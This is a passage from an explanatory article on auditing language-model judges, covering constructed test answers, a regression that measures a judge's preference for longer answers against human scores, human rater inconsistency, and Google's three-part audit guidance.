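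Developers already use constructed cases in this way. The education company MagicSchool had the opposite problem to AICET's, with 21 judges that flagged far too many acceptable messages. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how the company softened the rubrics, chose a judge model for each task, and required repeated runs to agree before flagging a message. The company used one set of invented cases to measure how often the judges raised a flag, and another, containing only egregious failures, to check that the judges still caught them. The share of flags that were justified rose from 0.6 to 49 per cent, and the judges still caught every case in the second set. But that set can't show whether the softer rubrics let subtler failures through.

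Fifty questions are enough to find large effects. If an effect's standard deviation across questions is 1 point, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.28 points with 50 questions and 0.14 with 200. If the judge compares answers instead of scoring them, the evaluator can measure how often each longer version beats the bare one.

### Comparing the judge with people

Constructed answers are simpler than real ones, which may mix useful facts, errors and padding in the same paragraph. An evaluator should therefore also compare the judge's assessments of real answers with people's, and check whether they differ more as answers get longer.

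Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to do this with a regression:

judge's score − people's average score = *a* + *b* × (length − average length) / standard deviation of length.

The slope *b* is the number of extra points the judge gives, compared with people, when an answer is one standard deviation longer. Subtracting the human score makes this better than a plain correlation between score and length. If longer answers really are better, people should score them higher too, and the subtraction cancels out that shared increase.

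In Kishore's example, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time, and three people and three language models score the requests from 0 to 5. The requests average 31.4 words, with a standard deviation of 9.5. For each standard deviation of extra length, the models' scores rise by 0.23 points relative to people's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.32). A request of about 50 words, two standard deviations above the average, therefore gets almost half a point more from the models than from people.

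These data are simulated, and Kishore built the preference for length into them. The example is therefore evidence that the regression can find such a bias, but not that real judges have one this large. None of the usual checks revealed the bias. Repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, the models' average score was within 0.01 standard deviations of the human average, and the correlation with human scores was 0.88.

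If the judge is told to give extra credit for correct information beyond the reference answer, the human raters it is compared with must follow the same instruction. Otherwise, the regression slope for length will include the bonus that the evaluator asked for. Running the regression with and without the instruction would also show whether the instruction makes the judge favour longer responses more strongly than people do.

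### When the human scores are wrong

The regression treats human scores as the standard, but people make mistakes too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that people disagree with one another, favour answers that confirm their false beliefs, and may miss subtle errors in long answers. They cite figures showing that people agreed with one another only 66 per cent of the time on one well-known set of comparisons and 63 per cent on another.

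People can also be inconsistent in their own judgements. Feng and colleagues measured how often a verdict on two answers changed when their order was reversed. On complex tasks, people's verdicts were inconsistent in about a third of the pairs. The best language models were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Having the models write their own rubric before judging reduced the inconsistency by 16 per cent. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but this result gives some support for explicit criteria.

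Missed errors matter most when the judge gives extra credit. Suppose a long answer contains three false additions that neither the judge nor the human raters notice. Both give it the same high score, so the difference between their scores is zero and the regression shows no bias. The six-version test avoids this problem because the evaluator wrote the false claims and knows which they are.

A sensible precaution is to have human raters check an answer's added claims against sources before scoring it, and to have them score some answers twice. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks have no data on whether human raters agree with their own earlier scores.

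Human preferences for length are also hard to interpret. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues asked ten people to compare short and long answers to 50 questions. The long answer won on 31 questions and the short one on 12, with 7 ties. They conclude that people want longer answers, but the short answers were bare phrases from the dataset and the long ones were written by a model, so people may have preferred the long answers for their useful additions, or just because they were full sentences.

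### Google's audit and what to add to it

Google's guidance on auditing judges, published in October 2026, has three parts: checking that the judge gives the same answer the same score each time, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using several judges instead of one (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

For the second part, Google recommends measures that correct for agreement by chance, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most answers are good. Suppose 90 per cent of answers are correct and a judge performs at the rates from AICET, accepting 96 per cent of correct answers and catching 25 per cent of incorrect ones. It is right 89 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepts everything. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure on which chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement 1, is only about 0.25.

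The third part includes giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Google also recommends running at least two different models on the same answers. In Kishore's simulated data, the dependability of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 with a single prompt and model, 0.78 with five runs of the same pair, and 0.88 with four runs spread over two prompts and two models.

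But several judges can share a bias. All of Kishore's simulated models favoured length, so the calculation counted that preference as part of the true score, which made the scores look more dependable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) argues more generally that models can agree because of a shared bias or a memorised shortcut.

A judge could therefore pass all three parts of the audit and still reward false additions. It might reward them every time, human raters might miss the same errors, and a second model might rate the same claims as correct. The six-version test would catch this, and it takes little work to run once somebody has written the answers.

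The evaluator should hold back some questions while revising the prompt. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a guide for web developers, similarly advises refining the prompt until the judge matches human verdicts and then testing it on new inputs. The evaluator should also repeat the test when the judge model changes, since the same prompt may affect another model differently. Kishore warns that companies update their models without notice, so the evaluator should record the exact version and rerun the test from time to time, even when nothing seems to have changed.
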